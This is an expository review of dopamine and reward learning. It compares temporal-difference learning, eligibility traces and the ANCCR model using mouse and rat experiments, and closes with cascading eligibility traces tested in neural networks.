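In 2005, Pan and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in awake rats and did not see the response move gradually through the delay. The neurons also kept responding to the reward for some time after they began responding to the cue. In the TD models of the time, the response to the reward disappeared before the response to the cue developed.

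The ten-state chain from earlier shows why this pattern suggests eligibility traces. When the value of the first state reaches half its final level, the error at the reward has fallen to 0.004% of its original size under one-step TD, but only to 48% with λ at 1. Pan and colleagues could accurately reproduce their recordings only with long-lasting traces and a low learning rate, and they took this as evidence that the brain uses eligibility traces.

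Seventeen years later, Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, did find a gradual shift in mice, in both dopamine neuron activity and dopamine release. In the preprint of this work, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2020), seven untrained mice smelled an odour for one second and received water two seconds after it ended. Early in training, dopamine during the wait was highest shortly before the water. The peak then moved towards the odour by about 4 milliseconds per trial, and it did so in every mouse.

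At that rate, the peak takes 250 trials to move one second. Meanwhile, a dopamine response to the cue would be of limited help in crediting an action that came before the cue, because the error is still spread over the delay. When an odour that had never led to water began to do so, experienced mice learned to expect the water within a single session, and their dopamine peak shifted faster too.

The mice licked in anticipation of the water, and this movement could have distorted the recordings. But the licking peaked almost a second after the dopamine, and its timing did not shift consistently during training.

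The two sets of results can be reconciled. Amo and colleagues simulated TD(λ) and found a very small error moving back through the delay. Their recording method responds slowly and averages over many neurons, which makes such a small, spread-out signal easier to see. A simulated learner that used only the full return (λ = 1) showed no shift even after the same smoothing. A gradual shift is therefore evidence against the longest possible traces, but not against shorter ones. Amo and colleagues also suggest that λ may increase with training, which would make the shift more like a jump in well-trained animals.

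An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, is harder to fit into either account. The dopamine response to an expected reward shrank within a single session, but the response to the odour took weeks to develop. The mice's licking showed that they had learned long before then to expect the water. If dopamine carried a TD error, the response lost at the reward should have appeared somewhere in the delay between odour and water. Amo and colleagues think that the earlier recordings were too slow to show a shift over a short delay, so they used a longer one.

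### A circuit that computes a difference

Dopamine activity that looks like a TD error does not prove that the brain uses the TD algorithm. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* describes a model that produces similar activity from two competing eligibility traces, without TD learning. To distinguish such explanations, researchers need to know how the brain produces the signal.

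In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) found a circuit in mice that compares value at successive moments, the central step of TD learning. It runs from neurons with D1 receptors in the lateral nucleus accumbens to midbrain dopamine neurons.

In the first experiment, the mice smelled an odour, and light then stimulated the dopamine fibres in this region. Campbell and colleagues adjusted the light to release about as much dopamine as a drop of water would. After training, the odour alone made the dopamine neurons fire, and their activity dipped when the stimulation did not come. The D1 neurons also responded more strongly to the odour after training, but not to the dopamine itself. Their activity therefore resembled a value, a prediction of what was coming. Neurons with D2 receptors did not show this change.

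These learned dopamine responses were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. The gap between the odour and the stimulation was also at most a second, so a short synaptic trace could have bridged it.

In the second experiment, Campbell and colleagues directly stimulated the D1 neurons of untrained mice. The dopamine neurons fired a burst that peaked within a tenth of a second, and then their activity fell below normal. The burst was unexpected because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to. They probably excite dopamine neurons indirectly, by silencing other neurons that inhibit them.

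A burst followed by delayed inhibition amounts to a subtraction. At each moment, the dopamine neurons receive excitation that depends on what the D1 neurons are doing now and inhibition that depends on what they were doing just before. If D1 activity stands for value V, the result is close to the TD error in continuous time, which without a reward is

δ = dV/dt + (ln γ) × V

The first term is the rate at which value is changing, and the second is negative when γ is below 1. When V is constant, the first term is zero, so the error is negative. This makes sense because value should rise as a reward gets closer, so a constant value means the reward is not getting any closer.

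As predicted, the dopamine neurons' activity settled below its normal level during three seconds of steady stimulation, and stronger stimulation pushed it lower. Ramps of stimulation also had the expected effects, such as a dip when a rising ramp suddenly stopped. An equation with γ fixed at 1 fitted the data substantially worse than one that allowed discounting.

The best estimate of γ was 0.53 per second, so the value of an approaching reward would nearly double every second. According to Campbell and colleagues, the balance between the excitation and the later inhibition determines γ. If so, a physical property of the circuit could set how strongly an animal prefers earlier rewards.

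In a third experiment, which used real water, Campbell and colleagues silenced the lateral nucleus accumbens with a drug. The dopamine neurons then responded much more to expected water and less to the odour that predicted it, but their response to unexpected water did not change. These results are consistent with the region normally supplying the prediction, and they suggest that the circuit matters outside the artificial task.

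Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that other researchers welcomed the result but had reservations. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham doubts how far it applies to mice behaving naturally. The experiment measured facial movements, and Costa would find it more convincing if the stimulation changed the animals' choices. The mice were also awake, so other brain regions could have contributed. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton called the study beautiful, but noted that it does not explain how the brain works out a reward's value or how different areas use the error.

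In Vijay Namboodiri's rival model, ANCCR, animals look back from a meaningful event for its causes. Namboodiri, of the University of California, San Francisco, said the findings do not "totally rule out" ANCCR because it also involves calculating a difference. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory produced the findings, does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine.

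### Neurons with different discount factors

With γ at 0.53 per second, a reward five seconds away is discounted to 4% of its full value, and one thirty seconds away to almost nothing. A cue for such a distant reward would hardly affect dopamine, so it could do little to shorten the gap that a trace has to bridge.

In 2025, however, Paul Masset and colleagues reported in *Nature* that individual dopamine neurons in mice had different discount factors. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When Rewards Arrive*, a neuron's discount factor in one task was correlated with its discount factor in another. This suggests that the discount factor is a property of the cell and not only of the task. Masset told Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology that researchers had previously taken the variation for noise.

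A range of discount factors gives information that a single one cannot. Suppose one neuron has a γ of 0.5 per second and another has 0.9:

| Expected reward | Value with γ = 0.5 | Value with γ = 0.9 | Second value divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop in 1 second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 2 drops in 2 seconds | 0.50 | 1.62 | 3.2 |
| 4 drops in 3 seconds | 0.50 | 2.92 | 5.8 |

The first neuron alone cannot distinguish the three rewards. The ratio of the two neurons' values depends only on the delay, so it gives the time when the reward is due, and from that the reward's size can be worked out. With many neurons, the brain could in principle recover a schedule of expected rewards. Averaging over the neurons would also make discounting more hyperbolic, as in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model.

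Neurons with a high γ are the most useful for a distant reward. With a γ of 0.95 per second, a reward thirty seconds away keeps 21% of its value, enough for a cue to produce a clear response. Alexandre Pouget, who led the theoretical work, told Neuroscience News that some neurons focus on rewards a few seconds away and others on rewards a minute away or more. The second group must be far from typical, because Campbell and colleagues cite an overall estimate of 0.56 per second from one of the tasks. A high γ lets dopamine respond to an earlier cue, but it does not make an action's trace last longer.

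### Dopamine as a learning rate

The D1 circuit can produce a TD error, but synapses might still use dopamine for something else. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, argue that it controls how much an animal learns from each trial, while another signal determines the direction. In simplified form, the two readings are

TD error: change = α × dopamine × trace

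Learning rate: change = dopamine × performance error × trace

In the temporal-difference account, the learning rate α is fixed and dopamine can be above or below its normal level. In Coddington and colleagues' model, dopamine only scales the change to the policy. The model learns this policy directly from a performance error, without first learning values. The error depends on how quickly the animal collected its reward compared with how quickly it expected to.

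In one experiment, thirsty mice learned to expect sweetened water 1.5 seconds after the start of a tone. The water came whatever they did, but they got it sooner if they were already licking. Among nine mice, those with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials showed the least preparatory behaviour 600 trials later. This would be unexpected if a larger dopamine response meant a larger error to learn from.

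In the main test, one group of mice received brief stimulation with the water only on trials when they had licked beforehand, and another group only on trials when they had not. The stimulation added dopamine, roughly doubling the natural response to water.

If dopamine is an error or a simple reinforcer, extra dopamine after licking should strengthen licking. The learning-rate model predicts that it will weaken licking. A mouse that licks in advance is already close to its best performance, so chance variation mostly makes it slower than expected, and its average performance error is negative. A mouse that has not licked can hardly do worse, so its average error is positive. If these errors are −0.2 and +0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, for example, the resulting changes of −0.02 and +0.02 cancel. If extra dopamine doubles the rate only on trials with licking, the changes become −0.04 and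 +0.02, so the mouse gradually licks less.

The results matched this prediction. By the end of training, mice stimulated after they had licked did less licking before the reward than mice stimulated when they had not licked. The groups were small (five and six mice), but the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.002). None of the error-based models that Coddington and colleagues simulated predicted the correct direction of change for both groups.

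Stronger stimulation reversed the effect. When light pulses lasted half a second instead of 0.15 seconds and released several times as much dopamine as water does, extra dopamine after licking made the mice lick more. Many experiments have used stimulation this strong, so some of the evidence that dopamine acts as a reinforcer could come from doses that an animal would rarely experience.

Coddington and colleagues also paired a flash of light with stimulation of natural size about 750 times, and the flash never came to raise dopamine. They measured a response to the flash of 0.0 ± 0.2, on a scale where the response to water was about 1. This result is compatible with Campbell's first experiment, where the effect was very small. An effect of 5% would be 0.05 on that scale, too small for the experiment by Coddington and colleagues to detect.

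Rats that changed how fast they learned provide evidence against the learning-rate reading. In *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024) offered rats between 5 and 80 microlitres of water on each trial, and the range of offers occasionally changed without warning. The rats started trials sooner when recent offers had been good. 347 rats adjusted their start times faster just after a change in the range than later, so their learning rate had gone up.

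Mah and colleagues measured dopamine in 14 rats and found that its response to each offer followed the prediction error. An offer of 20 microlitres raised dopamine when the rat had been receiving small offers and lowered it when the rat had been receiving large ones. But for the same prediction error, the response was no larger when the rats were learning fast, so something other than dopamine must have controlled the learning rate in this task.

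These were trained rats adjusting to new conditions, whereas Coddington's mice were learning a task for the first time, so both findings could be correct. Both readings still require a trace. If dopamine sets only the learning rate, the distal reward problem becomes somewhat harder, because a second signal that gives the direction of change must also reach the right synapses while their traces last.

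### Differences between regions of the striatum

Most of these recordings come from the ventral striatum, where dopamine fits a prediction error best. In *A Spectrum of Time Horizons for Dopamine Signals*, Wei, Mohebi and Berke found prediction errors in three regions of the rat striatum, but on different timescales. Dopamine changed slowest in the ventral striatum, faster in the dorsomedial striatum and fastest in the dorsolateral striatum. This range could help an animal learn both rapid movements, where feedback comes within a second, and long searches for food.

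Campbell and colleagues also found the burst and delayed inhibition in both dorsal regions, which suggests that the whole striatum may share the same basic computation. Their estimates of γ were closer to 1 there than in the nucleus accumbens. This would mean a longer time horizon in the dorsal regions, which does not fit the order that Wei and colleagues found, but the differences were not statistically significant.

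Dopamine responses also develop at different times in different regions. In Coddington's mice, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens responded to water from the start, while dopamine in the dorsal striatum responded to the tone and the water only after further training. A synapse in the dorsal striatum may therefore receive no useful dopamine signal early in learning, however long its eligibility trace lasts.

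In other regions, dopamine may signal something other than a reward prediction error. In the medial nucleus accumbens, its release seems to track value more than changes in value. In the tail of the striatum, it may help animals learn about threats or other striking events. Campbell and colleagues did not test either region, so it is unknown whether the same subtraction happens there.

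## Does the brain learn by looking back from each reward?

The brain may learn partly by looking back from each reward, but researchers disagree about the evidence. Mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, which a backward-looking theory explains better than standard temporal-difference (TD) learning. TD learning explains more simply why extra rewards given without a cue weaken a learned response.

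Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory developed a rival to TD learning that looks back from each reward. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) introduced the model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations, pronounced "anchor"). A TD learner that hears a click estimates how much reward will follow, whereas an ANCCR learner waits until food arrives and then checks its memory for a click. Jeong and colleagues argue that looking back takes less work because rewards are much rarer than cues.

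### How ANCCR finds a cause

ANCCR also uses eligibility traces, but not in the way that TD(λ) does. In TD(λ), the error multiplies the trace. In ANCCR, the animal compares the size of a cue's trace at the moment of reward with its usual size:

1. Every cue and every reward leaves a trace, which decays.
2. At each reward, the animal updates a running average of the cue's trace at such moments.
3. It also continually updates a second average, of the cue's trace at any moment.
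4. It subtracts the second average from the first. A positive difference means that the cue precedes rewards more often than chance would produce.
5. It converts this backward association into a forward prediction of how often reward follows the cue.
6. It combines the backward and forward measures into a net contingency. When this passes a threshold, the animal begins to respond to the cue.

Suppose a feeder clicks five seconds before each pellet, once a minute, while a tap drips at random every ten seconds on average. Each sound adds 1 to its own trace, which decays with a time constant of five seconds. When a pellet arrives, the click's trace is 0.37 and the drip's averages 0.5, so a rule that gave credit by trace size alone would favour the drip. Subtracting each trace's overall average favours the click instead. The drip's trace averages 0.5 overall, which leaves zero, while the click's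 averages only 0.08, which leaves 0.28.

The fifth step uses Bayes' rule:

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue preceded reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If the feeder clicks before all ten pellets in a session but also clicks 90 times without delivering food, the backward association is 100%. Multiplying that by the ratio of pellets to clicks gives the forward prediction, 1 × 10/100, or 10%.

Dopamine signals whether an event is worth explaining, taking into account the causes the animal already knows. A reward is worth explaining from the start, and a cue becomes worth explaining once the animal has learned that it causes reward. When dopamine signals such an event, the animal looks back for its cause among the earlier events recorded in the traces.

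### Tests against TD learning

The two theories make the same predictions for many classic experiments, including blocking. Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the predictions differ, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core of mice. The table lists eight of these tests, with the predictions of conventional TD models.

| Test | TD prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sucrose at random times, every 12 seconds on average, for mice new to it | Response to sucrose shrinks slightly with experience | It grew |
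| The same task, sorted by the time since the last drop | Larger response after a short wait | Larger after a long wait |
| Delay from cue to sucrose lengthened from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | No significant change |
| Cue repeated without sucrose | Response to the cue disappears along with licking | It remained well after licking stopped |
| Free sucrose added between trials | No change, if the learner ignores the time between trials | Response to the cue fell |
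| Second cue during the wait for the first cue's sucrose | Dopamine dips | A smaller but positive response |
| Two cues in a row before sucrose | Response to the later cue grows first | Both grew together |
| Dopamine neurons inhibited from the second cue to the sucrose | No learning about the first cue | Every mouse learned |

The first result is especially hard for TD learning to explain, because a completely unexpected reward should produce the largest error. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn that sucrose was good.

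Other results count only against particular versions of TD learning. With long eligibility traces, two cues in a row can gain value together, because the error at the reward reaches both. The prediction for the longer delay depends on the discount factor. Six more seconds would reduce the cue's value to 2% of what it was at a discount factor of 0.53 per second, which Campbell and colleagues estimated, but only to 74% at 0.95 per second.

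Jeong and colleagues also saw no gradual shift of the dopamine response from the reward back to the cue, whereas Amo and colleagues did. Jeong's group acknowledges that some other set of TD states might fit all their data, but objects that a theory that allows any choice of states can't be proved wrong.

### One tenth of the rewards, the same learning

The theories also differ on how much an animal should learn from each reward. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice with a quarter-second tone, followed one second later by a drop of sucrose. One group had 50 trials a day with about 60 seconds between them, and another had six with about 600 seconds between them, so both trained for about an hour a day.

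The mice with long waits began to lick in response to the tone after 8.8 trials on average, and those with short waits after 94. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 3.6 trials in the long-wait group and 36 in the short-wait group. Both groups eventually licked about equally often when they heard the tone.

Burke and colleagues then trained groups with waits of 30 and 300 seconds, and one with waits of an hour. The last column of the table is the average number of trials multiplied by the average interval between rewards.

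| Wait between trials | Trials to learn | Approximate training time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 100 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 101 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 85 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 89 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When rewards are 30 to 600 seconds apart, the number of trials needed to learn is almost inversely proportional to the time between rewards, so the total training time hardly changes. A line fitted to the logarithms of the four averages has a slope of −1.06, and exact inverse proportionality would give −1. The rule fails when rewards are an hour apart, where it predicts learning in 1.3 trials.

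The rule also held for punishment. Mice heard a 15-second tone and received a mild shock two seconds after it ended. One group received a shock about every 45 seconds and the other about every 136 seconds. The group with the longer interval learned to freeze at the tone after a third as many shocks, and dopamine responses to the tone scaled in the same way.

*Publisher Correction* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, August 2026) realigned the licking plots for one example mouse in the one-hour group. The correction does not affect the results.

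### Is it the rewards, the cues or the days?

Mice with long waits between rewards also have fewer trials a day, so each drop might be more novel, and they have more nights in which to consolidate what they have learned. To test whether these differences affected learning, Burke and colleagues gave another group 60-second waits but only six trials a day. These mice learned as slowly per trial as the original 60-second group.

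Long waits also give an animal time to learn that the apparatus itself does not predict sucrose, which could make the tone stand out. But mice on the six-trial schedule still learned slowly when they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes each day.

The next two controls added events to the 600-second schedule. In one, the mice heard a different, unrewarded tone about once a minute. They still learned in nine trials, so the overall rate of sounds did not matter. In the other, they received two free drops of chocolate milk between sucrose trials and learned in 12 trials. The rule would predict about 27 trials if every reward counted equally and 8.5 if only sucrose counted. The interval between rewards of the same kind therefore seems to matter most, although the mice may have treated the two sweet liquids as somewhat alike.

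In all these groups, sucrose followed every rewarded tone, so the interval between rewarded tones was the same as the interval between sucrose drops. To separate the two, Burke and colleagues kept the 60-second wait but delivered sucrose on only half of the trials. The mice should need about 91 rewards to learn if the interval between tones determines how fast they learn, but about 44 if the interval between rewards does. The eight of ten mice that learned needed 45, so leaving out half of the rewards did not slow their learning.

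When only a tenth of the tones led to sucrose, dopamine responses to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed in the 600-second group. The rule fitted licking less well, since the mice needed a median of 16 rewards to start licking, compared with 8 in the 600-second group and 89 in the original 60-second group.

These results also count against an older proposal that the speed of learning depends on the ratio of the time between trials to the delay between cue and reward. Leaving out rewards does not change that ratio, so the number of rewards needed should have stayed the same. Related theories hold that animals learn faster when a cue provides more information about the timing of rewards. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* describes mice that could earn rewards about every 20 seconds except during an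 80-second tone. Their dopamine changed abruptly when the tone started and when it stopped. A TD error would also change at those times, because the value of the situation changes.

In these experiments, the tone always came 1.25 seconds before the sucrose, so they do not show whether the rule holds for longer delays. They also concern cues rather than actions, because the mouse received the sucrose whatever it did.

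### Why the learning rate should follow the interval

A learner with a fixed learning rate learns the same amount from a pairing whether the previous one was a minute or an hour ago. Every group should therefore need the same number of pairings, and training should take ten times as long when the waits between pairings are ten times as long. If a value takes 94 pairings to reach half its maximum, it will reach only 6% of its maximum after nine.

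Some TD models do produce an effect of trial spacing. If the learner has states for the time between trials, these states gain less value when rewards are rare, so the cue causes a larger prediction error. Burke and colleagues tried many settings of such a model, but even the best one needed more training time as the time between trials grew.

ANCCR leads to the observed rule because its two kinds of memory have to cover the same period. The animal updates the backward association only at rewards, but it updates the overall rates of cues and rewards continually. Combining an association averaged over the last hour with rates averaged over the last minute would give a wrong prediction if conditions had changed during the hour.

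Suppose the animal updates the rates every dt seconds with a small learning rate α₀. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − α₀ of the old estimate. Over one inter-reward interval (IRI) there are IRI/dt of these updates, but only one update of the backward association, with learning rate α. Both memories fade equally fast if

1 − α = (1 − α₀)^(IRI/dt)

When α is small, this is close to

α = α₀ × IRI/dt

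so the learning rate per reward is proportional to the interval between rewards. The settings that best fitted the mice give a memory with a time constant of about 83 minutes. The learning rate is then 0.013 with 60-second waits and 0.11 with 600-second waits.

The exact equation also explains part of the failure at one hour. A learning rate cannot exceed 1, so it must eventually level off. Increasing the wait sixfold, from 600 to 3,600 seconds, raises the rate by a factor of only 4.5. But the number of trials fell by a factor of only 2.4, so something else must also limit learning from so few rewards.

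Burke and colleagues compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit on which lower is better. ANCCR scored 347 and the standard TD model 446. An older psychological model, in which a stimulus needs time to recover before the animal can fully process it again, scored 374. When they gave the TD model a learning rate that grows with the inter-reward interval, its score improved to 353.

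The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed learning rate than against TD errors. Burke and colleagues call the modified TD model ad hoc, because TD learning updates at every moment and does not explain why the rate would depend on rewards of one kind. However, Mah and colleagues found that rats changed their learning rate while dopamine still carried a prediction error. A TD learner could plausibly have a separate mechanism that adjusts its learning rate to the environment.

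Replay is another possible explanation. If a mouse replays each pairing during the wait, longer waits give it more practice per reward. Burke and colleagues doubt this because the frequent unrewarded tones should have competed for replay, yet they did not slow learning. If the brain mainly replays rewarded events, replay could be how it learns by looking back from each reward.

The half-rewarded mice provide a more direct test of the error signal. In TD learning, once a cue has gained value, dopamine should dip when the expected reward fails to come. In six mice, dopamine responded to the tone after an average of 25 unrewarded trials, but the dips appeared only after 107. This fits ANCCR, in which a missing reward has no meaning to the animal until it has learned the association. A TD model that learns the timing of the reward later could also fit.

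### Dopamine ramps and a trace that adapts

In ANCCR, the trace's time constant also depends on how often events occur. It should be long when rewards are rare and short when rewards are frequent, to avoid crediting irrelevant events.

In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested this indirectly by measuring dopamine ramps, the gradual rises in dopamine that sometimes occur as an animal approaches a reward. Mice heard an eight-second tone and received sucrose one second after it ended. The tone either stayed at one pitch or changed pitch steadily, and the changing pitch showed how close the reward was. The wait between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds.

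Dopamine ramped up only when the waits were short and the pitch changed. The ramps appeared on the first day of these conditions and disappeared on the first day after either condition changed. A second group of mice, trained in a different order, gave the same result. Mice that ran down a virtual corridor for sucrose also had ramps only when the waits were short.

Treating each pitch as a separate cue shows why a short trace would produce a ramp. If the time constant is half the inter-reward interval, as in ANCCR's best fit to Burke's data, it would be about 8.5 seconds with short waits and 32 seconds with long ones.

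| Wait between trials | Trace of the first pitch when sucrose arrives | Trace of the last pitch | Last divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0.35 | 0.89 | 2.6 |
| 55 seconds | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.3 |

With short waits, the late pitches are much more strongly associated with sucrose than the early ones, so dopamine rises during the tone. The associations are similar across all the pitches when the waits are long.

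However, Floeder and colleagues inferred the trace's duration from the shape of the dopamine signal without measuring a trace, and other theories explain dopamine ramps as value or as TD errors. The ramps were weaker after a longer wait, but only the most recent wait had a significant effect. If the time constant follows the average rate of events, earlier waits should matter too. Floeder and colleagues suggest that the time constant adapts very quickly.

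An adaptive trace would help with the distal reward problem because it would last longer where rewards are rare. The same fit gives a time constant of about five minutes when rewards come ten minutes apart, but traces in slices of striatum and cortex last only seconds, so the brain would need some other kind of memory.

### Extra rewards with and without a cue

The strongest evidence for TD learning in this dispute comes from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory, which also found the D1 circuit that computes a difference in value. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice with two odours. Water followed odour A 75% of the time and never followed odour B. On 40% of trials, nothing happened. The mice learned to lick after odour A.

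Qian and colleagues then replaced the empty trials for two groups of mice. One group received water with no odour before it on 75% of those trials. The other received the same extra water, but always after a third odour, C. In both groups, odour A was still followed by water 75% of the time, but it now preceded only half of the rewards instead of all of them.

The mice that received free water licked less after odour A, but those that smelled odour C before the extra water licked as much as before. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both groups, but less in the odour C group. The backward association had weakened equally in both, so ANCCR predicts about the same loss in each. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of settings for the model, and none reproduced the difference.

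TD learning explains this by the value just before odour A. The error at the odour is the value after it minus the value before it. Free water can come at any moment, so it raises the value of waiting. Extra water that comes only after odour C raises it less, because the mouse has to wait for the odour first and later rewards are discounted. Suppose the value after odour A is 0.6. If the value of waiting is 0.1 at first, 0.3 with free water and 0.15 with odour C, the errors at odour A are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.45.

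This works only if the learner represents the time between trials in the right way. A TD model without states for that time predicted no change in either group, and one with a perfect clock predicted about the same fall in both. The most successful model had two states, one for early in the wait and one for when the next trial might start, and represented uncertainty about which one it was in.

The mice's licking supported this model. After odour B, mice in the free-water group stopped licking and then slowly resumed, as if their expectation of water rose as the next trial approached. Neural networks trained on TD errors developed similar representations of the wait, even though the researchers didn't supply them with any states.

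These results weaken one of the eleven tests, in which free sucrose reduced the response to a cue although a TD model confined to the trial predicted no change. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues trained rats with two cues, each paired with a different food, and then gave one of the foods for free. Only the response to that food's cue weakened. Both ANCCR and the TD models that Qian and colleagues used predict this result.

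### The reply: generalization and erased memories

Namboodiri's group responded in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the mice partly treated odours A and C as the same cue because both preceded the same water. Some odour still came before every reward, which protected the response to odour A. Free water had no odour before it, so it weakened both the general association between odours and water and the specific one between odour A and water. The mice learned about odour C unusually fast, which supports this explanation.

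ANCCR fits Qian's results once it includes such generalization. But the generalization was added to fit a known result, much like adding an adjustable learning rate to TD learning. The new experiments by Jeong and colleagues are more informative because they test a distinctive prediction about forgetting.

When a cue stops leading to reward, an animal stops responding to it, but usually relearns quickly if the rewards return. In ANCCR, the backward association survives the period without rewards because the animal updates it only when a reward arrives. Giving the reward without the cue would erase it.

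Mice first learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sucrose half the time. Then tone A stopped leading to sucrose. During this stage, one group heard only tone A, while another also heard tone B, which still led to sucrose. After a further stage without any sucrose, the original conditions returned. The first group started licking to tone A again within a few trials. The second group relearned as slowly as it had learned the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned.

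Many TD theories explain preserved memories by assuming that the animal infers a new context when rewards stop and keeps its old values unchanged. One such model could explain the difference between these two groups, so Jeong and colleagues trained a third group. These mice heard only unrewarded tone A for five days, as the first group did, and then only tone B with its sucrose on the following days. If a new context had protected the memory of tone A, the mice should have relearned it quickly, but they relearned it slowly, as ANCCR predicts.

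Dopamine at the time of the reward was necessary for the memory loss. When Jeong and colleagues suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after the sucrose that followed tone B, the mice later relearned tone A quickly. This fits the view that dopamine allows the backward association to change.

The kind of neural network that succeeded in Qian's experiment did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups. But Namboodiri's laboratory ran most of the experiments that favour ANCCR, so it would be valuable for another laboratory to repeat the three-group experiment.

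### An experiment to separate the theories

Neither theory explains all of these results without extra assumptions:

| Result | TD learning | ANCCR |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine moves gradually from reward to cue (Amo and colleagues) | Predicts it with short or moderate traces | Does not predict it |
| Trials to learn fall in proportion to the inter-reward interval | Needs an added rule for the learning rate | Predicts it, except at very long intervals |
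| Free extra rewards weaken a response more than cued ones | Predicts it with suitable states between trials | Needs generalization between cues |
| Later rewards without the cue erase its memory | Existing models fail | Predicts it |

Researchers could test the two explanations of the cued rewards against each other by repeating Qian's experiment with a shorter delay between odour C and the extra water. In TD learning, the water then becomes more like free water, because the mouse discounts it less while waiting for an odour. Qian and colleagues therefore predict that the response to odour A will weaken more.

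If generalization protects the response to odour A instead, the response should persist at least as well with a shorter delay. An odour would still precede every reward, and its trace would be stronger when the water arrived.

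## What happens when the delay outlasts the trace?

When a reward comes long after the trace has faded, an animal or a program needs another way to connect the reward with the action that caused it. A cue that comes before the reward can provide a signal sooner, or the learner can keep or recreate a record of the action until the reward arrives. Making the trace last longer helps less, because a longer trace also keeps more of the irrelevant events in between.

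### Why a longer exponential trace is not enough

An exponential trace always gives the newest event the most weight. Suppose a reward arrives T seconds after its cause, and similar events keep occurring in the meantime. The analysis by Legenstein and colleagues supports a time constant equal to T. Even then, the events after the cause have 63% of the trace's total weight, and the other 37% is split between the cause and everything before it.

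If a new event occurs every 0.2 seconds, the cause has 3.7% of the total weight when the reward comes after two seconds, 0.7% after ten seconds and 0.06% after two minutes. Repetition can still single out the cause, as it did in Izhikevich's network, because the irrelevant events vary from one reward to the next. But the number of rewards needed to average them out grows in proportion to the delay.

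### Traces that peak late

A trace could instead be largest when the reward is due, as some synapses in the cerebellum and perhaps the striatum suggest. Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues, in *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces*, build such a trace from a chain of n quantities. The chain imitates a series of chemical reactions in which each product sets off the next:

dh₁/dt = −αh₁ + h

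dh₂/dt = −αh₂ + h₁

…

dhₙ/dt = −αhₙ + hₙ₋₁

Here h is the activity at the synapse, α is the rate at which each quantity decays, and the last quantity, hₙ, is the trace. A burst of activity raises h₁ immediately, then h₁ raises h₂, and so on, so the effect takes time to reach the end of the chain. At t seconds after a brief burst, the trace is proportional to

tⁿ⁻¹ × e^(−αt)

With n = 1, the trace is an ordinary exponential. With more stages, the first factor makes the trace start at zero and rise, and the second factor eventually brings it down. The peak comes at t = (n − 1)/α, so setting α to (n − 1)/T places the peak at the delay T. For a ten-second delay and six stages, α is 0.5 per second.

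Dividing the formula by its peak value gives (u × e^(1−u))ⁿ⁻¹, where u is t/T. Setting this equal to one half gives the width of the peak:

| Trace | Age of events with at least half the maximum weight | Width | Weight of an event half as old as the cause, relative to the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, time constant T | 0 to 0.69T | 0.69T | 165% |
| 2 stages | 0.23T to 2.68T | 2.45T | 82% |
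| 6 stages | 0.56T to 1.62T | 1.06T | 38% |
| 10 stages | 0.66T to 1.45T | 0.79T | 18% |

The exponential trace has the narrowest window, but the cause, whose age is T, falls outside it. The cascades' windows are centred near the cause but are still wide. For a ten-second delay, the ten-stage cascade's window is 7.9 seconds wide and contains about 39 events at five per second. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many stages, and narrowing it to a single event would take about 14,000 stages.

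Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues tested cascades by training networks to recognise images. A new image appeared every 0.2 seconds, and the error signal for each image arrived while the network was processing later images. Each neuron received its own error signal, so the experiment tested temporal credit assignment without the difficulty of learning from a single shared reward.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ordinary traces worked well with delays of up to two seconds, or ten images, but broke down at four seconds or more. Cascades with more stages kept accuracy high with delays of up to ten seconds. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, ordinary traces lost accuracy at every delay tested. Cascades did better, but their advantage shrank as the delay grew. At four seconds, even the ten-stage cascade's weight changes were poorly aligned with the ideal direction.

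Networks could still learn two simple control tasks with long delays and few stages. But in a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders, networks using cascades scored at most half as much as a network with a perfect memory of its past activity, even at the shortest delay. Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues suspect that mixing neighbouring moments does more harm in a complex game, where each moment depends on the last, than in a random series of images.

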